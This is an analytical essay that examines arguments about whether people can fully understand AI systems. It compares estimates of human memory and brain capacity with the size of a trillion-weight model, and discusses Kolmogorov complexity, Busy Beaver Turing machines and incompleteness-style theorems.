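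Some philosophers think an account can be partly false and still provide understanding. Catherine Elgin compares scientific models to a paint sample in a hardware store. The sample may differ slightly from the true shade of jonquil yellow, but customers can still learn from it what the colour is like. She argues that the ideal gas law similarly helps people understand real gases, even though it leaves out some of the forces between molecules.

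Henk de Regt, who works on scientific understanding, distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding and says that neither guarantees the other. In his view, a scientist who understands a theory can use it, for instance by recognising its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. He and Victor Gijsbers have argued that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, understood combustion even though phlogiston does not exist.

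Khalifa is more guarded about such cases and argues that the false parts of a theory contribute nothing to understanding. Strevens, who requires a correct explanation, thinks idealisations help by showing which factors make no difference. For example, the long-range forces between gas molecules are so weak that scientists can set them to zero and still derive how pressure changes with volume. On this view, people learn something true from the idealisation, which is that those forces do not matter here.

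This dispute has limited bearing on Yampolskiy's argument, because the pigeonhole principle limits how much a person can know about a system, not whether what they know is true. An account can be entirely true and still leave out almost everything. For example, it is true that the R-pentomino settles down after 1,103 steps, but that statement leaves out what happens during those steps. If understanding comes in degrees, a person who cannot fully understand a mind may still come very close, and counting states does not show how close.

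### Knowing every weight of a network

Developers can read every weight in a neural network, but they do not understand the network completely. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help explain why. In 1982 he distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of that algorithm. A pocket calculator's goal might be to add two numbers, its algorithm might be to add them column by column and carry, and its implementation is the circuits that do this. An electrician could trace every wire in the calculator without noticing that it adds.

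Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks. The implementation is the multiplication of large tables of numbers by the weights, plus the hardware that does it. They say that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation in formal terms. Researchers can compute the output for any input, change any part of the network as precisely as they like, and repeat experiments exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist with perfect knowledge of every particle. But researchers usually don't know the algorithm, because training produced it and nobody wrote it down.

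Researchers can have all of a model's weights and still disagree about which algorithm it uses. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that two teams gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of how the same model performs the same task. An explanation that predicts the right outputs can still be wrong, since a different algorithm could produce them too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want each stage of an explanation to match what happens at the corresponding stage inside the network.

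The tablebase has almost the opposite problem. Its programmers know the goal and the algorithm and can read any entry, but there are far too many entries to learn. A network might be hard to understand for the same reason if its algorithm were mostly a long list of special cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also raise the possibility that a network relies on concepts no human can form. Researchers could not understand such a network even if it were small, and neither version of the pigeonhole argument is about that kind of obstacle.

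### Which standards support the two versions

The states version works if full understanding means knowing a system's complete configuration without looking at it, as when someone keeps track of the counter. If a person's memory is smaller than the disk, the disk has some possible contents that they could never know. The argument also works if full understanding means knowing every relevant element, provided the present configuration counts as relevant. It applies to prediction too if the person sees only the system's inputs and has to keep track of the rest in their head, as in the brackets example.

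The states version fails for the other standards if the person can look at the system's present state, for the same reason it fails for the counter. The grid in the Game of Life has infinitely many possible states, but someone who knows the rule can answer what-if questions about the next step from any of them.

The version of the argument about designs follows from more of the standards. A person in the same state of mind about two AI systems would make the same predictions for both. So if full understanding means predicting every output, the person needs a separate mental state for each design that behaves differently. The same is true if it means explaining everything a system does, rebuilding all of its behaviour from a compressed account, or answering every what-if question about it. If it means knowing every detail, the person needs separate mental states even for two designs that always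 behave alike.

Yampolskiy requires only high accuracy, so two designs that rarely differ could share a mental state. This loosens the limit but does not remove it. Suppose a person has to guess at least 90% of the bits on a disk correctly. The same guesses can be that accurate for two disks only if the disks differ in at most 20% of their bits. But two disks filled with coin tosses usually differ in about half. Many possible disks therefore differ from one another by more than 20%, and each of them needs its own mental state. If the disks are large enough, the person doesn't have enough mental states for all of them.

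The designs version of the argument fails if full understanding means knowing the facts relevant to a purpose, unless that purpose requires telling apart more designs than the person has mental states. Wilkenfeld's account is of this type because it requires only the kind of information that is useful in the context. Strevens's and Khalifa's accounts are also of this type when they are about a single event. For example, someone who only wants to know whether a chess program ever makes an illegal move needs one mental state for yes and another for no, however many programs there are. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out knowing the answer, although finding it may still be very hard.

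## Counting the states of a brain and of an AI system

The designs version of the argument doesn't limit understanding of designs shorter than B, the number of bits a human mind can hold, so whether it applies to any real AI system depends on the size of B. Estimates of the information in a human brain or mind range from about 10^9 bits to more than 10^42, mainly because some measure what the matter in a person's head could store and others measure what a person actually learns and remembers.

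### The physical limit

A brain probably has a finite number of possible states, even though many quantities in it, such as the voltage across a cell membrane, seem to vary continuously. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius R and total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and fits in a sphere with a radius of 7 cm. With E as its mass times c², the limit is about 2.5 × 10^42 bits, so the number of possible states would have at most about 8 × 10^41 digits.

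Other physical limits give very different numbers. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a preprint on systems that measure themselves, puts the ceiling for a brain-sized surface at 8 × 10^67 bits. That figure is higher because it allows for as much matter as the space could hold without collapsing into a black hole. The brain's entropy gives a much lower limit, since a physical system's entropy restricts how many bits it has available, according to *Computational capacity of the universe*. A brain is mostly water, and standard entropy tables imply about 6 × 10^26 bits for 1.4 kg of water at room temperature.

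Nearly all of those bits describe where individual molecules are and how fast they are moving. Two people could be thinking the same thing even if their brains differed in the position of one water molecule. The physical limits support the premise that a human mind has finitely many states, but they are far too high to be useful estimates of B.

They also concern possible states, and a brain passes through very few of these. The same preprint calculates that a brain running on 20 watts could rewrite at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every change of state overwrites at least one bit, a person goes through fewer than 2^104 states in 80 years. A 13-byte memory has 2^104 possible states. If the argument counted only the states a person actually enters, almost any electronic device would have more states than a person.

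### What synapses can store

Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely the brain sets these strengths. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. They then searched the block for places where one nerve fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of another cell.

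Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so they ought to be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the brain is. Bartol and his co-workers used size as a measure of strength, since the two are closely related. Across 17 pairs from three animals, size typically varied by only about 8% within a pair, whereas the largest synapses in the block were about 60 times the size of the smallest. That range has room for about 26 sizes that an observer could reliably tell apart. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse can store about 4.7 bits.

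A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that gives 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from the number of synapses. With a stricter test for telling two sizes apart, Bartol and colleagues still found about 23 synapse sizes, or 4.5 bits per synapse. But their sample was small and came from one part of a rat's brain, and nobody knows how well the figure applies to a whole human brain.

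The total could be too low, because synapses have properties besides strength. Nowinski (2024, *On human nanoscale synaptome*) calculates how much storage a complete record of human synapses would need. The amount depends on whether the record includes only which cells each synapse connects or also its location and dimensions. A complete state of the brain would also include which cells are firing, but this adds little. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is either firing or silent, describing their activity takes 8.6 × 10^10 bits, about 0.02% of the lower estimate for synapses.

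However, the total is probably much too high as a measure of memory. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reach 5 × 10^14 bits by the same method and call it a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every combination of synaptic strengths would produce a working brain. The total also counts stored information that the brain may be unable to use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an ideal observer could inspect each synapse directly, but a brain can retrieve only what affects the firing of its cells.

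### What people take in and remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people hold in long-term memory without counting synapses. He used measurements of how quickly people take in and lose this information, and he also calculated how much they would need for various tasks that depend on memory. His estimates were around 10^9 bits, or about 125 megabytes, which is at least 470,000 times less than the estimate from synapses. He suggested that people can recall facts so flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than storage alone requires. He did not regard his figure as a limit on what the brain can do, and he called a follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

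Zheng and Meister measure how fast people can use information by counting the different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

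Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate, because people also take in information slowly. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a champion at solving it blindfolded looked at it for 5.5 seconds first, which is about 12 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at about 18 bits per second. Most of the activities that Zheng and Meister list fall between 5 and 18, although they give 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Their figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a rough average, and the rate for someone studying a written specification could be several times higher.

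At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 2.5 × 10^10 bits in 80 years, or roughly 3 gigabytes. This is 25 times Landauer's estimate of how much people remember, and the two estimates are compatible if people forget most of what they take in.

In a published comment, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected to the figure. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), they argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the case for conscious tasks convincing.

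This objection matters less for understanding a design than for neuroscience, because the signals that keep someone upright in their chair do not help them understand the specification they are reading. A more relevant worry is that people might learn a great deal without noticing. The eyes and other senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, and some of that could change the brain without reaching awareness.

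Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world in which edges covered only about 40 of the usual 180 degrees. Even if it adapted perfectly, it gained only about two bits, since log2(180/40) is roughly 2. The example shows that a large change in the brain can reflect very little information. It doesn't show that this is true of all unconscious learning, and Zheng and Meister say only that nobody has convincingly proposed how such learning could absorb much more information.

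*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025), a preprint about conscious experience, gives a far higher estimate. It assumes that a moment of experience takes 200,000 bits to describe and that people can distinguish 15 moments per second. Over 100 years this comes to about 9.5 × 10^15 bits, roughly 300,000 times the total from Zheng and Meister's rate. But one moment is usually much like the next, so this method counts many of the same details repeatedly. It also includes everything that people forget almost at once, which makes it a poor guide to what they could know about a design.

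### The weights of a model and the states it runs through

Mistral Large 4 is a recent open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. It has about 1.05 trillion weights, which at 16 bits each take up 1.7 × 10^13 bits, or about two terabytes.

Training does not seem to use all of that space to store information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better only by memorising them. They then measured how many fewer bits it took to write the data down with the model's help. As they added data, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

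At 3.6 bits per weight, Mistral Large 4 could memorise about 3.8 × 10^12 bits. This is an extrapolation, because the largest models that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, 700 times fewer. The rate also differs between kinds of model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment, which would reduce the total to about 8 × 10^11 bits. Neither result measures the model's description length, which is how briefly someone could describe the network, rather than how much data it can memorise.

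The number of bits in the weights determines how many different models of that size there could be. It does not determine how many states one trained model can be in, because the weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The context (the text the model has received and produced so far) and the activations (the numbers the network computes from that text) do change. Activations can fill many gigabytes of memory, but apart from small rounding differences, the weights and the context determine them, so the model cannot have many more states than there are possible contexts.

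Suppose a model processes text in fragments called tokens, with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a context that holds a million tokens at once. Since 131,072 is 2^17, each token takes 17 bits, and a full context takes 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. By this measure, the running model has far fewer possible states than a person, even using Landauer's low estimate of human memory. If the model could save notes to a disk, it would have more possible states, because the disk's contents would also be part of its state.

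### Comparing a person with a trillion-weight model

| What is counted | Bits | Compared with the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit for a brain | 2.5 × 10^42 | 1.5 × 10^29 times larger |
| Strengths of human synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 | 28 to 280 times larger |
| Information a person takes in over 80 years | 2.5 × 10^10 | 670 times smaller |
| Information an adult remembers | about 10^9 | 17,000 times smaller |
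| Weights of the model, at 16 bits each | 1.7 × 10^13 | the same |
| Data the model could memorise, at 3.6 bits per weight | 3.8 × 10^12 | 4.4 times smaller |
| Context of a million tokens | 1.7 × 10^7 | about a million times smaller |

A person reading the weights at 10 bits per second would need about 53,000 years. At 45 bits per second, the fastest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's list, it would take about 12,000 years.

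This comparison is a little unfair to the person. Zheng and Meister count a typed letter as one bit because English is predictable, but the figure for the weights includes every digit, whether or not it affects what the model does. Even with fewer bits counted per weight, reading them all at 10 bits per second would take more than a lifetime. It would take 12,000 years if each weight counted as 3.6 bits, and around 2,600 years if each counted as 0.8 bits.

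### Which count the argument needs

The estimate from synapses seems closest to what Yampolskiy means when he says that a human mind has finitely many states. If B is that large, counting sets no limit on understanding a model of this size, because there would be enough brain states to match each possible setting of its weights with a different one.

However, a person has to learn about a design before they can understand it. If someone studied a model for years, and a slightly different model would have given them exactly the same information, they couldn't tell which of the two they had studied, however much spare capacity their synapses had. The number of designs a person can distinguish is therefore limited by how much information they can take in. This puts the best estimate of B for the designs version at no more than 2.5 × 10^10 bits, and closer to 10^9 if the person has to remember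 it all at the end.

With either of these values, almost none of the possible settings of a trillion weights could have its own state of understanding. This would be true even if the rate were far off, because a person would need to absorb about 6,700 bits per second for 80 years to take in all the weights, and none of the activities that Zheng and Meister list exceeds 50 bits per second. The conclusion would be wrong only if people learned much more about designs unconsciously than anyone has so far shown.

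As before, the count does not show that any particular trained model is one that a person cannot fully understand. A trained model might have a description much shorter than its weights.

The states version of the argument should compare a person with a single running model. A model with fixed weights and a two-megabyte context does not have more states than a human mind. It would have more if it had a large enough disk, but, as with the counter, the extra states alone would not make it harder to understand.

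### Whether people can have infinitely many thoughts

A finite number of brain states limits understanding only if it also limits what people can think. *How many thoughts are there?* (Porpora, 2013) argues that the number of possible thoughts is infinite. The paper criticizes the physicist Max Tegmark, who reasons that in an infinite universe with finitely many possible arrangements of matter in each region, every person must have exact duplicates somewhere. Tegmark assumes that physical duplicates have the same thoughts, which could not always be true if there were infinitely many possible thoughts but only finitely many arrangements of matter.

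Porpora's main argument is about whole numbers. If people could have only finitely many thoughts, there would be a largest number, N, that anyone could think of. But anyone who can think of N can also think of N + 1, so N is not the largest. He concludes that people can think of infinitely many numbers.

The philosopher Benjamin Curtis replies to him in *On There Being Infinitely Many Thinkable Thoughts*. Curtis first questions whether "the largest thinkable integer" picks out a number. It resembles the phrase "the least integer that cannot be referred to in fewer than one hundred syllables", which contradicts itself because it refers to that integer in fewer than one hundred syllables. He also shows that the same reasoning would prove something false, that people will have infinitely many thoughts before the Earth comes to an end. If N were the largest number that anyone on Earth will ever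 think of, people could still go on to think of N + 1.

His other objection depends on what makes two thoughts different. Many philosophers believe that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In an example from Hilary Putnam, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms, because other people in their community know the difference. Philosophers call content that depends on surroundings wide content. The narrow content of a thought is the part that a physical duplicate of the thinker would share in any surroundings.

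Curtis imagines an endless row of locked rooms with one person in each. The first person thinks that 1 is odd. All the others share a single physical state, and each thinks that the number one greater than their left-hand neighbour's number is odd. The second person's thought is therefore about 2, the third's is about 3, and so on. If wide content counts, the people in the row have infinitely many different thoughts, although their brains are in only two states. Tegmark can accept this, because he needs only a finite number of narrow thoughts.

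If only narrow content counts, Porpora's argument fails at the step from N to N + 1. Someone who thinks about "one more than the largest thinkable integer" has a description in mind but cannot tell from it which number it describes. Curtis doubts that such descriptions have wide content, but his reply works whether or not they do.

Porpora also argues that a person who believes there are only nine planets must believe that there are fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on forever. Curtis answers that this assumes what Porpora is trying to prove. Some of those numbers may be too large for anybody to think about, in which case nobody could hold beliefs involving them.

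Curtis's reply seems right, and his row of rooms also shows why wide content would not help anyone understand more AI systems. The people in the second and third rooms are thinking about different numbers, but neither knows which number it is, and they would give the same answer to any question about it. Similarly, two engineers whose brains were in identical states might each be looking at a different AI system and thinking it was safe. One could be right and the other wrong, but anything one knew about their own system, the other would also believe about theirs.

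## Why the size of a system does not settle how hard it is to understand

The weights of a trillion-weight model take up hundreds of times more bits than a person takes in over a lifetime, but a person could still understand the model if it had a much shorter description. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest possible description, and Yampolskiy and later writers have used it to argue that people cannot fully explain some AI systems. But a short description sometimes does little to help people understand a system. Mathematicians have failed for years to understand a few programs that are only several bytes long.

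### Most strings have no shorter description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A short program can also print the first million binary digits of π, even though they look random. For a million coin tosses, usually no program is much shorter than one that contains all the tosses. The complexity depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can include an interpreter for the other.

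Most strings, like the coin tosses, cannot be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Compressing one by at least 10 bits requires a program of n − 10 bits or fewer, and there are only 2^(n−9) − 1 of those. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 512 can be compressed by 10 bits or more. Fewer than one in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more, however long the strings are.

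It is much harder to show that a particular string has no shorter program. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any formal system can prove high complexity only up to some limit. Suppose a reliable system could prove that a certain string has a complexity above a billion bits. A program could then search the system's proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the string. The program would need only the system's rules, a search procedure and the number one billion, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. This contradicts the proof that no program that short can print the string. For the same reason, nobody could prove that the weights of a large network cannot be described much more briefly, even if that were true.

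### From random strings to trained networks

Yampolskiy's 2019 argument treats explaining a decision as lossless compression, so it depends on these incompressible strings. He adds that an AI system could make only decisions it knows are compressible, but it would then sometimes pass over the best decision, which might be unsafe.

The argument is weakest where it moves from strings in general to the decisions of AI systems. The count covers every string of a given length, and nearly all of these would make useless networks if used as weights. Similarly, most strings of letters are gibberish that can't be compressed much, but English text compresses very well. Training produces an unusual group of strings, and we can't tell from the count how compressible they are.

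Developers can also regenerate a network's exact weights by repeating the training with the same code, data and random seed (the number from which the computer generates all its random choices), provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. Suppose a chess network with 100 million weights learns by playing against itself. It needs no outside data, so the rules of chess, the training code and the seed describe it completely. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 200 megabytes. If the rules, code and seed take up one megabyte, this description is 1/200 the size of the weights.

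Describing a large language model by its training data may not be any shorter than listing its weights. Ten trillion words of English would take up about 7.5 terabytes even at one bit per character, whereas a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up only two terabytes. There may still be some other description of the model that is shorter than its weights.

Some of the information in a network's weights makes no difference to what the network does. An engineer could reorder the units in a layer of 1,000, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes. Specifying one of these orders takes about 8,500 bits. An explanation of the network's behaviour can leave out those bits, even though a lossless copy of the weights has to include them.

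The short description of the chess network doesn't explain its play either. People who have the code know how the network came about, but they would have to train it and study the result to find out why it sacrifices a knight in a certain position. Yampolskiy quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author as saying that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information in strings "but not the complexity to understand them". This is a problem for his argument, which depends on the length of explanations.

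### Rao's complexity gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to functions instead of files, so the order of the units no longer matters. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. Rao treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. According to his complexity gap theorem, if g is simpler than f by more than a certain constant, their outputs differ for at least one input.

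To prove this, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then f and g would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. So f could not be more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption. The constant is unnecessary if we measure the complexity of both in the same programming language.

The theorem therefore follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. It is a bit like observing that two books of different lengths cannot have identical text. The theorem would apply equally to a tax table or a weather model, and nothing in its proof concerns what people can understand.

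Rao calls a function interpretable if its complexity is at most k bits, a threshold he says represents the cognitive capacity available for understanding it. But he gives no value for k, so the theorem does not show which AI systems are too complex for people. Setting k to Landauer's estimate of about a billion bits would assume that people can understand every program shorter than that.

### How wrong a simpler explanation has to be

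The gap theorem guarantees only that a much simpler explanation will be wrong about at least one output. Suppose a program takes inputs of 100 bits and answers "no" to all except one, which is a randomly chosen password. The program needs roughly 100 bits to store the password, while the explanation "it always answers no" needs hardly any. The explanation is right about all but one of the about 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs, so its average error is negligible, but people who relied on it would not know that there was a password.

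Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, and the theorem implies little about the average. His general lower limit on worst-case error is the smallest amount by which an output can change. For a yes-or-no answer, a change that small is still a complete mistake, but for a score that can take any value, it is practically zero.

Random functions are much harder to approximate. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose a yes-or-no answer for each of the 2^n inputs of n bits. Rao claims that every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That limit is too high, because an explanation could list the answers for 60% of the inputs and give all the others whichever answer is more common among them. It would take about 0.6 × 2^n bits and be wrong for at most 20% of the inputs. Rao's proof does establish the claim for explanations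 of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits. But trained networks are not random functions, and they can often answer new inputs well because they have learned patterns from old ones, which would be impossible if a coin toss determined each answer.

An explanation can also be simple if it only has to cover inputs close to a given one. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants a score between 0 and 1, and an extra $1,000 of income never changes the score by more than 0.01. If one applicant scores 0.62, then "the score is 0.62" is accurate to within 0.05 for any otherwise identical applicant whose income differs by at most $5,000.

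Rao's proof that local explanations can be short uses a constant as the explanation, giving the same answer for every input near the chosen one. For a larger neighbourhood, he divides the inputs into small regions, each with its own constant, but he does not count the bits needed to store all the constants. So the proof works only when the neighbourhood is small enough for a single constant. Such an explanation is not very informative, because it repeats the model's output without giving a reason for it. LIME, a method Rao mentions, is more useful because it fits a simple formula to the model's outputs near the chosen input. The formula can show people which features raised or lowered the score.

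To cover every input, Rao divides the range of each feature into intervals. Ten intervals for each of 100 features give 10^100 regions, and he concludes that models with many features are particularly difficult to explain. But that number comes from his method, and many models have much simpler explanations. For example, one line is enough to explain a model that averages the 100 features.

### Five-state Turing machines

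If short programs were always easy to understand, Kolmogorov complexity would at least identify some systems that people can understand. Turing machines are a good test of this because they can be extremely small. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of squares, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one square at a time. A table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which row of the table applies next.

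Computer scientists call these rows states, so a five-state machine has a table with five rows. A complete configuration also includes the tape, so there are infinitely many configurations. Each row has one rule for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1, which makes ten rules. Each rule has 21 possibilities, including an instruction to halt, so there are 21^10, or about 1.7 × 10^13, five-state machines. Specifying one takes 44 bits, less than a six-letter word takes up in a text file.

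In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with a given number of states can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros. Machines that never halt don't count. The maximum is 1 step for one state, 6 for two, 21 for three and 107 for four. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another ran longer before halting. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that no one would ever prove that 47,176,870 was the maximum.

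An online group, most of whose members had no academic position, proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. The group left out machines that duplicated others, which reduced the number to check to 181,385,789, and settled nearly all of these with programs called deciders (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). According to *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025), each decider specialises in one type of endless behaviour. Given a machine, it returns "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown".

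Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them takes more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a repeating loop. Another can be described in 44 bits, but its proof is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

The machine that runs longest is easier to understand. In 1993 the mathematician Pascal Michel showed that it repeats a short calculation, starting with x = 0. If x is divisible by 3, the machine replaces it with (5x + 18)/3. If dividing x by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, the machine replaces it with (5x + 22)/3, and if the remainder is 2, it halts. The values are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. A person with a pencil can do all 14 replacements in a few minutes.

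With six states the runs can be far longer. Blanchard, Briggs and their co-authors report that the current record holder halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), in which the number of 2s equals a tower of 65,536 2s. The machine never repeats a complete configuration, because if it did, it would loop forever. So it goes through far more configurations than a human brain could ever have, but people have proved that it halts.

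### Antihydra

No one yet knows whether another six-state machine, called Antihydra, ever halts. A six-state machine has twelve rules with 25 possibilities each, so specifying one takes 56 bits, or seven bytes. Like the five-state record holder, Antihydra repeats a simple calculation. It starts with 8 and keeps adding half the number to itself, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

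Only two of the first eight numbers are odd. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, about half of a long sequence would be odd, and Antihydra would almost certainly run forever. But the rule determines every number, and nobody has ruled out an extremely long run of mostly odd ones.

According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* (2026), the discovery of Antihydra in June 2024 showed that nobody can find the six-state maximum without solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture. That conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The wiki adds that several other six-state machines are of this kind, and that probabilistic arguments suggest an answer for all but one of them.

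If Rao's threshold were a thousand bits, Antihydra would almost certainly count as interpretable. In one sense this is fair, because people know all its rules and can explain every step. By Wilkenfeld's standard, they could also rebuild any short run from a very brief account. But they can't answer the most obvious question about Antihydra, which is whether it ever halts.

Sometimes people know exactly what a machine is for and still can't tell whether it will halt. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is false. A 748-state machine, whose rules would fit into about two kilobytes, searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs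 forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms are not enough to prove this.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. Henry Rice later extended this to every other property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others do not. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever prints "yes". If one could, applying it to a program that runs Antihydra and prints "yes" if Antihydra halts would settle whether Antihydra halts. The same method would work for any other machine, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

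Brcic and Yampolskiy use Rice's theorem to argue that people cannot always verify software or recognise in advance that an AI system intends harm. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, also argue that no method can verify every program. But someone who wants to understand one program does not need a method that works for all of them. Together, the deciders settled almost every five-state machine, although none of them worked for every machine. People now know that a five-state machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, so they can settle any five-state machine by running it for that many steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt.

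Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always finishes. In principle someone could check every possible input, although there would be far too many. The theorem becomes relevant again if the network runs repeatedly and can store unlimited notes. The theorem sets no minimum size for a difficult program, and Antihydra is a very small example.

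### Short programs that take a long time to run

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to go through its steps. Antihydra may be such a process, since nobody knows how to tell whether the billionth number in its sequence is odd without working through the earlier ones.

But it is hard to tell whether a process is irreducible or has a shortcut that nobody has found. Before Michel found the rule for the five-state record holder, someone who had only watched its tape might have thought it irreducible. The machine that enters a loop after 5.41 × 10^51 steps also has a shortcut. Running it that far at a billion steps per second would take about 10^35 years, so nobody could have found the loop that way.

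The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth that takes running time into account. A string's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. A million coin tosses have little depth, since the shortest program contains them and prints them. A million zeros also have little depth. A deep string has a short program, but that program takes a very long time to run, and no program of similar length is much faster.

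A long run does not always produce a deep string. After its 47 million steps, the five-state record holder leaves a tape with almost nothing on it but the pattern 001 repeated 4,095 times, which a short program can print almost immediately. The list of which five-state machines halt is probably much deeper. A short program could produce it by running each of the 181,385,789 machines for up to 47,176,870 steps, for a total of at most about 8.6 × 10^15 steps. The deciders produce the list faster, but they need much more code.

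The weights of the chess network may also be deep, because the short training program has to play an enormous number of games to produce them. This could be why the short description helps so little in understanding the network's play. But depth doesn't measure how hard something is to understand. The coin tosses have almost no depth, yet nobody could learn them all. There is also no general method for calculating depth, because that would require knowing the length of the shortest program.

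### Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem

Charlesworth's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy list as proven, sets a limit on comprehension that does not depend on a system's size. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains the theorem for AI researchers. The theorem concerns an agent A, which could be a person, a group or a machine, and a program S meant to determine whether other programs halt. S may give wrong answers or no answer. According to the theorem, if A can prove certain facts about when S is right and wrong, A can also prove that there is a halting question that A answers correctly and S does not.

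The proof constructs a new program, S′, which runs S on the question of whether S′ itself halts and then does the opposite of what S outputs. If S outputs "halts", S′ runs forever. If S outputs "does not halt", S′ halts. If S never outputs an answer, S′ also runs forever. So S gives either the wrong answer about S′ or no answer. If A can prove which of these three cases occurs, A can work out whether S′ halts, and so does better than S on this question.

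It follows that A cannot comprehend, in Charlesworth's sense, any program that is at least as good as A at answering halting questions. This includes an exact simulation of A, because A would have to do better than itself to comprehend it. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, concludes that either human thinking is not computational or people have a "blind spot" about programs that simulate it. He applies this to groups of people as well as individuals. Unlike attempts to apply Gödel's theorem directly to the mind, the argument doesn't assume that people never make mistakes. A can be wrong about any number of other programs as long as the required proofs about S are correct.

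Charlesworth's definition of comprehension is demanding. For every program P, A must be able to prove whether S gives a wrong answer about P, and what S answers, where such a proof exists. A must also be able to prove that everything S outputs is an attempt to answer the question, and to draw a few simple conclusions from these facts.

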